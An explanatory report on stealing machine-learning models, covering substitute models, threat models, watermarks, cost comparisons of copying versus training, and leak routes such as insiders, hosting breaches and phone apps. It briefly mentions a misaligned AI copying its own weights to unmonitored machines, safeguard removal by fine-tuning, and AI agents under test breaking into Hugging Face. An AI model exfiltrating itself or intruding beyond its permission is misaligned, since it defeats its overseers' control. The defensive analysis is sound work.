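# Model theft by attackers who cannot train their own models: threat models and the choice of defences

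## What model theft is, and what a threat model has to state

Model theft is copying a machine-learning model without its owner's permission. The thief may take the model file or train a second model on the first one's answers. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) surveys more than 100 papers on such attacks and the defences against them. The earliest dates from 2005, and most have appeared since 2016.

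Much of this research assumes that the thief copies a model because they lack the data, computing power or skill to train a comparable one. A defence that takes relatively few resources may be enough against such a thief, who lacks the means to get around it, but an owner who relies on one has prepared for the wrong attacker if the assumption is false.

### What there is to steal

Suppose a company sells a service that identifies crop diseases from photographs of leaves. Its product is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic that takes a photograph and gives a probability for each of 20 diseases. The result depends on the photograph and on some 20 million adjustable numbers, called weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research institute RAND, uses the word for everything a model learns in training, and two of its authors told the trade news site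 SecurityWeek that a model sometimes has trillions of weights. The layout of the arithmetic is called the architecture. Anyone who has the architecture and the weights can run the model.

Training sets the weights. The company collects, say, 200,000 leaf photographs, pays plant pathologists to label them, and starts with random weights. A program feeds the photographs through the network, computes a loss (a measure of how far the probabilities are from the correct labels), shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The company also has to choose the number of layers, the size of each shift and other settings that the program does not learn. Oliynyk and colleagues note that choosing well takes experience and often several rounds of training.

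A chat model works on the same principle at a much larger scale. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The software draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

Fine-tuning is further training of a network that already works. To add grapevine diseases, the company would start from its existing weights and train on a few thousand new photographs, for a small fraction of the original cost. Distillation trains one network on the outputs of another. The company might use it to make a small version of its classifier for phones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that developers routinely distill their own models, then discusses outsiders who distill models without permission.

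### Two acts under one name

One kind of thief takes the weights whole. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a large language model to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The head of the French company Mistral later confirmed that it was an internal model and that a business partner's employee had leaked it. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) discusses this case along with one that involved no leak. The Llama3-V team derived its model from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download, usually under a licence), without proper attribution, and withdrew its version after public scrutiny. Both count here as pirated copies, meaning a model's own weights, altered or not, in use without the owner's permission. The leaf company runs a similar risk if it puts the small version of its classifier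 into a phone app, because the weights are then stored on every customer's phone. *ML-DOCTOR* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2021) lists both reverse engineering of such models and data breaches as ways weights can leak.

A pirated copy computes exactly what the original computes, including its mistakes, and needs no more training. The thief only has to pay for hardware to run it, which is an ordinary laptop for the leaf classifier and a set of expensive specialised processors for a large chat model. The thief does not get the labelled photographs, the training code, or the reasons behind the company's choice of settings, so may struggle to produce the next version.

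The other kind of thief uses an ordinary customer account to collect the classifier's answers to a set of photographs, then trains a new network on them without ever accessing the weights. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, call the result a substitute model. This method is a form of distillation, but many other forms use the first network's internals and original training data, and the attacker has neither.

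How good is a substitute? Write f for the company's model, g for the substitute, and yᵢ for the true disease in test photograph xᵢ. Over N photographs,

accuracy of g = (1/N) · Σ 1[g(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

fidelity of g to f = (1/N) · Σ 1[g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)]

where 1[…] is 1 if the equation inside holds and 0 if it does not. Accuracy compares the substitute with the truth, fidelity with the original. The two can come apart. Say the company's model is right on 920 photographs out of 1,000 and the substitute on 900. The accuracies are nearly equal, yet fidelity could be anything from 82% (the two models never err on the same photograph) to 98% (they share nearly all their errors). The literature also uses a third measure, transferability, which is the share of inputs doctored to fool the substitute that fool the original too.

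How closely a stolen model matches the original varies widely with the task. Liu and colleagues attacked the same architecture, ResNet18, after training it on different image datasets. The substitute agreed with the original on 92.7% of cases for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, but on only 52.4% for STL10, a set of colour photographs. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of assembling query data as varied as the original training data. A report that an attacker "stole the model" can therefore describe a near-duplicate or a rather poor imitation. These figures come from one 2021 attack on small classifiers, so they don't indicate what a determined attacker could achieve now.

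A substitute also costs more to finish than a pirated copy, because the attacker pays for the queries and then for a training run. The run can be much cheaper if it starts from a public pre-trained network rather than from scratch, and Oliynyk and colleagues complain that papers in the field often don't report which starting point they used.

An attacker can recover the exact weights of a simple model from its answers alone. The 2023 survey by Oliynyk and colleagues reports that this takes one to four queries per weight for logistic regression and small neural networks, if the attacker already knows the architecture. At that rate the leaf classifier would take 20 to 80 million queries, if the method worked on it at all. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, describes exact extraction as impossible and even a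 functionally equivalent copy as computationally prohibitive. This conflicts with the survey's results unless it is read as a claim about models in general, which seems the sensible reading. For networks of commercial size, then, theft through queries nearly always produces a substitute.

This difference affects every later question about evidence. Boenisch (2020), in *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks*, observes that a thief who copies the weights unchanged probably copies any watermark too, but a substitute model is not guaranteed to inherit it.

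### The four parts of a threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and what resources they have. Vassilev and colleagues divide it into goals, capabilities and knowledge, while other authors also list incentives, actions and resources. Goal, knowledge, access and budget cover all of these.

The attacker's goal determines which measure of the copy's quality matters. A rival who wants to sell the same service needs an accurate copy. An attacker who wants to practise on the copy to fool the original later needs it to make the same mistakes as the original; *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) calls this the reconnaissance incentive. The threat model's description of the goal should also include where the copy will run. Boenisch notes that a copy used secretly within an organisation will most likely stay undiscovered, whereas the owner can send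 test questions to one that serves paying customers.

The attacker's knowledge covers the architecture, the training data and the defences. For data, Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish four levels. In the leaf example, these would be photographs from the company's own collection or the same distribution, leaf photographs from elsewhere, photographs of anything else, and no real photographs. Boenisch ranks knowledge of the defences from only suspecting that a watermark exists to having part of the secret that reveals it.

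Access is either white-box, where the attacker can read the weights, or black-box, where the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Definitions vary, however. Vassilev and colleagues include knowledge of the training data in "white-box". Liu and colleagues do not, and they note that much supposedly black-box work assumes the attacker knows the architecture. The narrow sense is more useful, with everything else the attacker knows listed separately under knowledge. Black-box access also varies in how much it reveals, since a service may return only the name of a disease, all 20 probabilities, or an explanation that highlights the suspicious part of the leaf.

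Most papers express the budget as a number of queries. *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (2023) gives the usual reason, that commercial services charge for each one. The count is easy to report but says little about money, and Oliynyk and colleagues would rather see the actual cost of producing the substitute. A cap on each account is also a weak guide to what one attacker can send in total. Anthropic alleges that three AI laboratories drew over 16 million exchanges from its chat model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which comes to fewer than 700 per account. (These laboratories train models of their own, so this is theft through queries without the usual helpless thief.)

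Here is a specimen, with invented figures, for a two-person firm that wants to undercut the leaf company.

| Part | What it has to state | The two-person firm |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the copy is for, how close it must be, where it will run | A public app of similar accuracy; fidelity has no value to the firm |
| Knowledge | Architecture, data, defences | The list of 20 diseases; 8,000 unlabelled leaf photographs; a free pre-trained network; nothing about the architecture or any watermark |
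| Access | Weights or answers, and how detailed the answers are | A customer account that returns the likeliest disease and its probability |
| Budget | Money, queries, computing, working time, tolerable loss of quality | €5,000; 40,000 queries; one rented processor; one engineer for two months; three points of accuracy |

This rough table suggests that the firm will run out of photographs long before it runs out of queries, so a cap of 40,000 queries would not hinder it much. Because the app is public, the company can examine it from outside. If one entry changed, and the firm could hire somebody who kept a copy of the weights, the query limit would be irrelevant. The firm would not need a substitute, and could spend the whole €5,000 on disguising the copy.

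Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and found that only a small minority stated a threat model explicitly. In some of those, the experiments departed from the stated model. The reviewers sorted the papers by four levels of attacker data, three kinds of model output, and whether the substitute shared the original's architecture. A quarter of the 24 possible combinations had not been studied. The least studied data level was data from the same problem area but a different source, which is what the two-person firm has, although the reviewers think this may be the most practical case. An owner who reads that a defence "stops model stealing" should check which of the 24 kinds of attacker it stopped.

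### What "cannot train" can mean

A resource-limited attacker lacks the data, compute, skill or time to train a model as good as the target. Theft makes up for some of these shortages more than others.

The classic reason an attacker cannot train their own model is a shortage of data. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) assumes a "data-limited adversary", who could train a model with enough labelled examples. Queries help this attacker directly, because the victim's model provides the labels that would otherwise have to come from pathologists.

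The victim model's answers help much less with a shortage of compute, because the attacker still has to train the substitute. That training is a minor expense for a leaf classifier but may be the largest one for a chat model. An attacker who steals the weights avoids that expense.

Skill is harder to specify. A later RAND report treats developers' know-how, which it calls algorithmic insights, as an asset separate from the weights and harder to protect because it is spread around an organisation. An attacker short of skill may be able to hire the right engineer instead of stealing a model. Finally, an attacker may be short of time. Training takes rounds of trial and error, but copying also takes time. In an example from Oliynyk and colleagues, an attacker who needs 3,000 queries and gets 1,000 free each day must wait three days.

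A threat model can therefore contradict itself. Boenisch points out that many published attacks on watermarks assume an attacker with plenty of data for further training, who might prefer to train a model from scratch. This objection is good when data is the scarce resource, but much weaker when compute is. An attacker may own a large collection of photographs and be unable to pay for full training, yet still manage fine-tuning, which needs far less compute and could damage a watermark. The owner should therefore state which resource a "resource-limited" attacker lacks.

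### Preventing a copy and identifying one

Access control is meant to prevent copying by limiting who can reach the weights, how many queries each user can send, and how much each user sees in return. In practice, query monitoring belongs with access control, because an alarm during the theft gives the owner time to close the account. Oliynyk and colleagues instead group monitoring with watermarking, because both detect theft without blocking it. Vassilev and colleagues warn that motivated attackers with ample resources can get around query limits and the detection of suspicious queries, which is another reason for a threat model to state the attacker's budget first.

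Watermarks and fingerprints let the owner recognise a copy after it has been made, but they don't prevent copying. They are useful only if the owner can find the suspect model, examine it, and act on the result. A watermark is a signal the owner puts into a model, for instance by training the network to give prearranged wrong answers to a set of odd pictures. A fingerprint is an identifying property that the owner finds in the model without changing it.

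Older papers make the same distinction between the two words. Boenisch reserves "fingerprint" for existing features of a model and mentions such methods only briefly, because they insert nothing. Xu and colleagues report that researchers working on language models increasingly describe planted trigger responses, once a standard kind of watermark, as fingerprints. They adopt "fingerprinting" as the name for everything that identifies a model, and then have to divide it into two kinds. An *intrinsic* fingerprint is computed from the unchanged model, f = F(M). An *invasive* fingerprint requires embedding, which turns the model M into a changed model M′ that carries a chosen signal f, and then extraction, which reads the signal from M′.

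The older usage is better for an owner because it separates methods by whether someone had to act before the model left the owner's control. An owner who never embedded a watermark can't add one to a copy someone else already has, but may still be able to take a fingerprint. This report therefore uses "watermark" for what papers on language models call an "invasive" or "embedded" fingerprint, and "fingerprint" alone for the intrinsic kind.

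"Watermark" can also refer to a statistical pattern in the text a chat model produces, meant to trace the text rather than the model. Xu and colleagues count a method as text watermarking even when it writes the pattern into the weights, if the aim is to trace text. The substitute also has many names, including surrogate, clone, knockoff and student model. *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* calls it a "piracy model", though the substitute contains none of the owner's weights and so is not a pirated copy in the sense used here.

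## Estimating whether an attacker would rather copy than train

Stealing a model is risky, so someone who could train an equally good one has little reason to steal. Researchers who study watermark removal use this argument to decide which attackers matter. *REFIT* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2021) argues that an attacker with enough data to train a good model is "generally less motivated to take the risk" of removing a watermark from someone else's. An attacker with much less data has a reason to pirate because training their own model would give a worse result.

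In *Fine-tuning Is Not Enough*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) apply the same reasoning to the attack itself. They require a removal method to use much less computation than training from scratch, because a thief who needed that much computation would train a model instead of stealing one.

The argument lowers the standard for a watermark, which no longer has to be impossible to remove. If removal takes the owner's whole training set, or as much computing as the original training run, then anyone able to remove the watermark could have trained a model without stealing one. But both groups state the argument as a premise, in a sentence or two, without giving any prices. They also treat being able to train a model as the same as being willing to pay for it.

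### What the thief is short of

Researchers agree more on the argument than on what the attacker lacks. Aramoon, Chen and Qu (2021) propose a watermark in *Don't Forget to Sign the Gradients!* and assume what they call the strongest adversary, who has the expertise and computing power to train a model but far less data than the owner. In *Neural Dehydration*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) describe an attacker who is unwilling to train because they lack at least one of data, computing power or expertise.

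| Paper | Data | Computing | Skill | Knowledge of the watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Far fewer labelled examples than the owner, but any number of unlabelled images | Enough to fine-tune | Not specified | Not the method used |
| Guo and colleagues | None of the owner's data, nor data from the same distribution | Much less than training from scratch | Not specified | Not the method used |
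| Aramoon and colleagues | Far less than the owner | Enough to train | Enough to train | Every existing method |
| Lu and colleagues | A small sample or none | May be short | May be short | That a watermark exists, but not which method |

All four papers restrict the attacker's data. Lu and colleagues introduce an attacker who may also face the other two shortages, but their experiments vary only the data, giving the attacker a few labelled examples, a few unlabelled ones from a related source, or none.

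The leaf company can reasonably assume that an attacker is short of data. At an invented price of €1 per photograph, labelling its 200,000 photographs costs €200,000, while the computing for one training run might cost a few hundred euros. The assumption is less reasonable for a large chat model. In Epoch AI's 2024 study *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, hardware made up 47–67% of development cost, research staff 29–49% and energy the rest, with no separate entry for data. Someone stealing such a model is more likely to be short of computing or staff. A watermark test in which the attacker has few examples therefore gives this owner little evidence about a thief with plenty of text and a small computing budget.

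One example from Aramoon and colleagues doesn't require any of these shortages. A company buys a licence to use a model in one product, then puts it into another product to avoid paying for a second licence. It already holds the weights, and it may have data and engineers too.

### A cost comparison

Attackers who don't copy can train a model, pay the owner, or settle for the best free model. The comparison below is this report's own, and its figures are invented. Copying pays if

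A + M + qL < the smallest of T, F and D

On the left are the costs of copying:

- A is the cost of acquiring the weights.
- M is the cost of altering and hiding the copy. It includes the removal cost, which is what an attacker must spend, in money, data and lost quality, to make a copy unrecognisable.
- q is the chance that the owner catches the thief and makes the claim stick.
- L is what the thief then loses.

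On the right are the alternatives:

- T is the cost of training a model of the same quality.
- F is the price of paying the owner for the same use.
- D is the value the attacker loses by settling for the best free model.

The sums of money all have to refer to the same use over the same period.

Suppose a thief can acquire a model for $50,000 and disguise it for $20,000, with a 10% chance of getting caught and losing $2m. The expected cost of copying is then $50,000 + $20,000 + 0.1 × $2m = $270,000. Training would cost $20m, a licence would cost $600,000, and using the free model would cost $1m in lost business. Copying is therefore $330,000 cheaper than the licence, the cheapest alternative.

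The next table gives the point at which copying stops paying when one figure changes and the rest stay the same.

| Figure | In the example | Copying stops paying at |
|---|---|---|
| A, acquiring the weights | $50,000 | $380,000 or more |
| M, altering and hiding | $20,000 | $350,000 or more |
| q, chance of getting caught | 10% | 26.5% or more |
| L, loss if caught | $2m | $5.3m or more |
| F, paying the owner | $600,000 | $270,000 or less |
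| D, settling for a free model | $1m | $270,000 or less |
| T, training | $20m | $270,000 or less |

With a licence on sale for $600,000, this thief would give up copying once M reached $350,000. If training were the only alternative, M would have to reach $19.75m. Suppose the owner's watermark raises M to $400,000. Copying then costs $650,000, so the thief does better to buy the licence. But $400,000 is only 2% of the cost of training, so an attack at that price would easily pass Guo and colleagues' test of efficiency, and a researcher would probably report the watermark as broken. Raising q to 30% would also make the licence the better choice, because copying would then cost $670,000.

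The attacker's decision can also change without any action by the owner. If somebody releases a better free model and D falls to $200,000, copying at $270,000 becomes the more expensive option. A defence therefore has to make copying cost more than the attacker's cheapest alternative, which costs at most as much as retraining and can cost far less. The owner can also lower the cost of that alternative by cutting the licence fee, although the lost revenue may exceed the cost of better security.

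M and q depend on each other because the thief spends M to reduce q. With $2m at stake, each percentage point off q is worth $20,000 to the thief. An owner who estimates q at 10% should therefore say how much disguise that figure assumes. For the licensee with a second product, A is zero because the licensee already has the weights, so the owner has only the watermark and the contract to deter copying.

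### What training and fine-tuning cost now

The invented $20m for training is close to the price of a large open-weight chat model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert computation into money with the formula

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

FLOP is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, a GPU is the type of processor that performs them, and utilisation is the share of the processor's peak speed that the run achieves. Denain and Wu assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour and, for most kinds of training, utilisation of 15–35%. The research organisation Epoch AI, which published their analysis, lists 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026. At 25% utilisation on processors with a peak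 of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, that run would take about 6.5 million GPU-hours and cost $10m to $20m at their assumed prices.

This covers only the final run, which produces the released model. Developers also pay for experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5bn on research and development computing in 2024, about a tenth of it on final runs. Two smaller Chinese companies disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. MiniMax had spent $141m over a year, 22.6% of it on final runs, and Z.ai had spent $216m, 12.3% of it on final runs.

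The owner's total research spending is too high a figure for T, because a follower can skip some of the experiments. Denain and Wu note that a competitor who learns what works from the leading companies could replicate their results for a fraction of the original cost. But the cost of the final run alone is too low for anyone who isn't sure what to run. If followers save on experiments, they should spend a larger share of their budget on final runs. In Denain and Wu's data, MiniMax fits this pattern and Z.ai doesn't, but they call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide error bars.

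T is much higher at the frontier. The most expensive single training run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023, according to Epoch AI estimates that Poleg charts up to July 2026 in *The price of the frontier*. Few attackers can pay that, so the assumption that a thief can't train is most likely to hold there.

The same hourly rates give a rough price for fine-tuning. Eight GPUs for a week cost $2,000 to $4,000. A run with a thousandth of Kimi K2.5's original training computation would take about 6,500 GPU-hours and cost $10,000 to $20,000. An attacker who can't afford training may therefore still be able to afford fine-tuning. Before estimating M, the owner needs to test whether fine-tuning at that price removes a particular watermark.

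### Free models

Open-weight models determine D, and for chat models they are now close behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the most capable open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months on its capabilities index. The difference in score was about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025, when the estimate was about three months.

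Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag again on 3 December with a different index. For each open-weight model, he counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

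A lag in months gives a rough value for D, because someone who steals today's best closed model is ahead of the users of free models only until a free model catches up. If the better model is worth an extra $250,000 a month to the thief, a four-month lag makes D $1m, as in the example.

Delay is expensive for the thief for the same reason. If a copy takes two months to acquire and get running, the thief loses $500,000 of the advantage, which raises the total cost of copying from $270,000 to $770,000, more than the price of the licence. Such delays are plausible when a thief gets the weights without the software that runs them. In *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing*, a forum discussion, one participant guesses that rebuilding the software would take at least "many person-months", and vastly more for an unusual architecture. The participant also thinks a thief would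 probably take important parts of the code, so the owner shouldn't count on the delay.

The lag also varies by task. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities (finding and exploiting weaknesses in software). In finance it may be close to zero, since PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark. The published lags may also be too short in general. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, compares public and private benchmarks and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though some of the difference may come from companies that host open models badly. An owner should test the best free model on the attacker's likely task before relying on any average.

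A free model still costs money to run, and its licence may not allow the attacker's intended use. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, a Japanese article on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, describes Kimi K3 as too large to run locally in practice. It still cost only about half as much to use as Claude Opus 4.8, which scored at a similar level on one general index. Moonshot tightened its licence terms between Kimi K2 and K3, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of the largest version of its Qwen 3.8-Max. In July 2026 the White House hinted that it might bar American companies from using Chinese models. A company prepared to steal a model might not obey such a ban, but one that did would have to fall back on Ergo, which at $250,000 a month raises D from about $0.8m to about $1.5m.

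Many businesses seem willing to settle for an open model. @IT cites a report that Chinese models, the best of which are mostly open-weight, handled 63% of business usage on the model marketplace OpenRouter in the first week of July 2026, up from 4.5% in early 2025. OpenRouter makes switching easy, so its customers are probably more sensitive to price than most, and the figure can't be taken as a share of the whole market.

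Free models therefore weaken the motive to steal a closed general-purpose model. They can make other kinds of model easier to replace or to misuse:

- **A specialised model built on a free one.** A rival can start from the same free model, so T is the price of fine-tuning plus the price of the data. With fine-tuning at $20,000, the data is the only serious obstacle, and the assumption that the thief lacks data becomes reasonable again.
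- **An open-weight model with a restrictive licence.** Lu and colleagues describe an attacker who accepts a research-only licence dishonestly, downloads the weights and uses them commercially. For this attacker A is zero. Access control can't help once the weights are public, so the owner depends on recognising the copy and enforcing the licence.

### Attackers who don't fit the assumption

Some firms that can train their own models copy anyway. MiniMax, one of the three laboratories that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude, could afford its own final runs, yet allegedly drew more than 13 million exchanges. A firm can copy to make its own training cheaper, a possibility the incentive argument omits by treating copying and training as alternatives. Copying then saves money if it reduces T by more than it costs. Cutting a $20m training run by a tenth saves $2m, far more than the $270,000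 in the example. An owner therefore can't rule out such competitors just because they have data, processors and skilled staff.

Other attackers can't pay the owner at any price, because the owner may not sell in their country or sanctions may forbid the sale. F then drops out of the comparison, and the cheapest alternative in the example becomes the free model, at $1m. Both of the defences that worked before now fail, because stealing costs these attackers only $650,000 or $670,000 in total. M would have to reach $750,000 instead of $350,000 to deter them. This is a problem for an owner who relies mainly on a reasonable price to prevent theft, since the people who can't buy have the strongest reason to steal.

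Some motives for theft have little to do with saving money. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, lists seven considerations for frontier models, in a blog post that he describes as hastily written. The first two are really reasons not to steal, as one commenter pointed out:

1. **Selling access to the public.** Banerjee expects no profit here, because the original developer has more processors and lower costs and could undercut the thief.
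2. **Learning how to build such models.** Weights reveal the architecture but not much else about how the developer made the model. An exception would be a model trained on the developer's internal documents, which might give away their contents when questioned.
3. **Removing the safeguards.** The thief could fine-tune the model until it no longer refuses harmful requests, then use it for mass surveillance or weapons development.
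4. **Selling the weights to another state.** A buyer might pay $100m or more, although Banerjee doubts that the weights are worth much if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind.
5. **Getting a model before its release.** This could be valuable if the model speeds up AI research, because a country that is behind could use it to catch up.
6. **Escape by the model itself.** A misaligned system might copy its own weights to computers that its developer doesn't monitor.
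7. **Publishing the weights on principle.** Activists might do this. Banerjee thinks states would not, because the world would learn that they had stolen the model.

The cost comparison fits the commercial motives well and supports Banerjee's doubts about them, but it fits early access less well. Nobody can buy an unreleased model, so F doesn't exist, and D is larger than the published lags suggest because those are measured from a closed model's public release. Raschka similarly notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Also, q is very small for a state that uses the stolen model only inside its own laboratories.

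An ownership claim does little to deter someone who wants a model without safeguards. A criminal group won't pay damages and gains nothing by disguising whose model it is running. In the example, qL falls to zero, and the group spends the $20,000 on removing safeguards instead of the watermark. Its total is $70,000, and making the watermark harder to remove or easier to detect doesn't change that.

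Open-weight models give this attacker an unusually good free alternative to theft. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the UK's AI Security Institute found open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten. A group that can do its work with capabilities that far behind has no need to steal a model. Open-weight models' safeguards are also easy to bypass because nobody controls access to the models.

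But the gap can widen suddenly. The institute (AISI) reports that two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen since it began testing. After a jump like that, D rises for anyone who wants the new capability without the safeguards, and A is the only one of the thief's costs that the owner can meaningfully raise.

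## Finding how the weights could get out, and controlling access to them

The cost of acquiring the weights, A in the comparison above, depends on the easiest route the owner has left open. A thief can get a whole copy by breaking into the owner's systems, or from a partner, an employee, a company that hosts the model, or an app or device that contains it. If the owner has published the weights, the thief can download them and ignore the licence.

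What the thief can then run depends mostly on the size of the file:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

The leaf classifier has 20 million weights. At 32 bits each, they take 80 MB, small enough for a phone. A chat model with 70 billion weights takes 140 GB at the usual 16 bits. Rounding the weights to 4 bits lowers quality somewhat but shrinks the file to 35 GB, small enough for a well-equipped desktop computer. The newsletter item *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at 4 bits, they take 1.4 TB and would need 18 processors with 80 GB of memory each.

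A thief without the machines to run a stolen model can rent them. In 2024, RAND estimated that running a leading model cost less than $0.005 per thousand tokens.

### Partners and insiders

A partner with legitimate access to the weights can leak them without any hacking skill. In 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and within weeks the weights were online for anyone to download. Mistral's miqu-1-70b (2024) also leaked through a partner that had the file. RAND cites press reports on both leaks and counts at least one case, "and arguably two", of a leading model leaking irreversibly. Miqu had 70 billion weights, few enough for a hobbyist to run a 4-bit version on a good desktop computer.

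The surest control is to withhold the weights from partners. OpenAI wrote in October 2023 that it shared the weights of its proprietary models only with Microsoft and gave other outsiders access through its online service, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Some partners have to run the model on their own machines, perhaps because their data can't leave the building. A different watermark in each partner's copy could show who leaked it but wouldn't undo the leak.

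Employees are harder to exclude. In November 2026 The Indian Express carried a Reuters investigation into security at OpenAI, based partly on accounts from five people familiar with its practices. They said that anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many unrelated projects, because most of the code sat in one shared repository. OpenAI replied that this repository doesn't contain the model weights and that the company keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict access controls. The article also reports that in October US agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. In January a jury convicted a former Google employee accused of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about Google's AI technology.

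These accounts concern know-how, and none describes a theft of weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that know-how can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. They think a company might reasonably protect its weights at a higher level than its know-how. A reviewer should therefore ask who can read the weight files, not just who can read the code.

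### Intrusion

An outsider has to get into the owner's network, reach a machine that holds the weights, and get a large file out before anyone notices. RAND lists 38 kinds of attack that could contribute to this, including stolen passwords, bribery and armed break-ins, and finds real-world precedents for the vast majority. Some need little money or ingenuity. The breach of the password-manager company LastPass, for example, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, for which a fix had been available for more than two years.

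AI models are also reducing the labour an intrusion takes. The security firm Hacktron AI told Reuters that three of its researchers used an Anthropic model in July 2026 to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there reached internal systems that included the shared repository. In the same month an autonomous system of AI agents broke into Hugging Face and accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The Indian Express identifies the intruders as OpenAI agents under test. Neither account mentions stolen weights. Hacktron's researchers are professionals, so their success is weak evidence of what a beginner could do with the same model, but it does suggest that owners can no longer assume a team of three is too small to be a threat.

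Some break-ins let an intruder use a model without getting a copy of it. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) reports that an xAI employee accidentally published an access key for at least 60 private and fine-tuned models. The key still worked almost two months after a security company first warned the employee. Anyone who found it could query the models, but the weights stayed on xAI's machines, and the company could end access by cancelling the key.

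For a thief who only wants to use a model for free, a stolen key may be better than stolen weights because the victim pays for the hardware. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Google's incident responders have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day from hijacked accounts. An owner who secures the weights but neglects the keys leaves this thief a cheap way to use the model.

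### Hosting providers

Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. In the first, which it discovered on 6 October, intruders used internal Fireworks credentials to get into customer accounts. In the second, on 23 and 24 October, intruders got in through an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's development machines. The company later said the first breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). 杨 (2026) describes the losses in a Chinese trade report, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, as fragments of datasets and unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers.

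"Incomplete models" could mean models still in training or partial copies of finished ones. A model near the end of training may work almost as well as the final version, whereas half a weight file may be useless. The Chinese wording favours the first meaning, but the account is second-hand. 杨 also reports that the intruders wanted access keys to resell, so they may have found the weights by accident. The case is good evidence that a host can expose its customers' weights, but not that anyone has run a stolen model.

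A host's customers depend on the host to tell them about a breach. The software company Notion says Fireworks notified it on 2 November, nine days after the second intrusion, and told it only on 6 November that the intruders might have accessed customer data. Notion used Fireworks partly to run open-weight models, whose weights are already public, but a customer who had uploaded a private fine-tuned model would have had more to lose.

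Stealing a model's weights can require very little skill. In 2023 the security company Lasso Security searched Hugging Face for access tokens (strings that work like passwords for software) that users had left exposed. It found at least 1,500, which gave access to more than 700 business accounts, and said it had obtained over 10,000 private models, according to TechRadar's *Millions of Meta LLama AI platform users could be at risk*. Many private models are fine-tuned versions of free ones, and their owners often store only the small set of weights that fine-tuning added. A thief who takes that small file can legally download the free model and run the two together on the same hardware the free model needs.

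After a suspected intrusion in 2024, Hugging Face removed tokens that covered whole organisations and made narrower ones the default, as SC Media's *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on its Spaces platform* describes. A narrow token limits what one mistake can expose. Fireworks replaced the affected credentials, withdrew excess permissions, isolated parts of its network and temporarily switched off self-service downloads of datasets. Customers can also reduce the risk by deleting finished models from the host, giving each program its own token, and putting a deadline for breach notices in the contract.

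### Apps and devices

If the leaf company's phone app contains an unprotected model file, a thief only needs to know how to open the app's package and recognise the file. The copy then runs on any similar phone or laptop. A firm that couldn't label 200,000 photographs may well be able to steal the model this way.

Encrypting the file stops someone who only looks through the package. But the app must decrypt the weights to use them, so the phone must hold or receive the key, and the decrypted weights are in its memory at some point. A thief who controls the phone can look for either for as long as they like. Encryption raises A here from almost nothing to the price of a few days' work by someone who can analyse running software. It can be worth having against the two-person firm, especially as it costs the company little.

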